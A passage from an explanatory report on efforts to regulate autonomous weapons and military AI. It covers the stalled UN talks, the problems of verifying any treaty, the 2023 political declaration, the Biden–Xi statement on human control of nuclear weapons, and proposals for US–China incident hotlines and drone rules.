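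The conference ended early on 21 November without settling that question. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The committee wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

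Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Support is wider at the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument.

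Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without waiting for consensus, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage other countries from buying them, but it might leave out the militaries most able to link weapons across theatres.

Any treaty would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a software update could allow a drone that now waits for an operator to attack by itself. Inspectors could examine records of who approved each attack, but a government might refuse to share them because they could reveal military secrets, or it might have altered them. Even genuine records would not prove that anyone had reviewed the strikes carefully.

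A treaty on weapons that select their own targets would also leave out strikes that software proposes and a commander hurriedly approves. To cover these strikes, the treaty would need rules on how much time and information a commander must have before approving one, and other governments would find compliance with those rules even harder to check.

#### Promises on military AI and nuclear weapons

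The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They promise to test military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is broader than the American directive because it covers software that advises commanders as well as weapons. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, which limits its value in a crisis between the largest powers.

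An early version of the declaration called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed more narrowly that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is easy to keep, since few leaders want to give that decision to a machine. It doesn't cover the software that might warn a president of an attack, so a leader who had six minutes to act on a false warning would still keep the promise by giving the order in person. The promise also doesn't cover a conventional strike that software proposes against a radar or command post used by both conventional and nuclear forces.

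#### Hotlines and incidents

After a meeting between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks on advanced AI. Such a channel could help if an automated weapon fired by mistake, because the government responsible could explain before the other side retaliated. It can't help if one side won't talk, as when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If a call takes ten minutes to arrange, it would also come too late to stop software that responds within two seconds, so the channel can prevent retaliation only if forces are able to wait for the call.

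Horowitz and Paul Scharre, the former official who warned of a "flash war", proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems in 2021, before Horowitz joined the Pentagon. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to manoeuvre their warships dangerously near each other. It also barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and the two navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement didn't end such incidents, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to sail there.

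An agreement on drones could set a minimum distance between patrols and a signal for a drone to send when it loses contact with its operator. Each side could measure the distance without inspecting the other's secret software, so this rule would be much easier to verify than a ban on autonomy. The signal would be harder to trust, because an attacker could fake it to get closer.

Governments could also agree to delay strikes in other theatres, for example by waiting an hour after an incident between unmanned vehicles, while keeping the right to defend forces under attack. Satellites could detect many missiles launched before the hour was up, but not a cyberattack. A government might still refuse the rule, because an opponent could stage an incident and use the hour to move its launchers.
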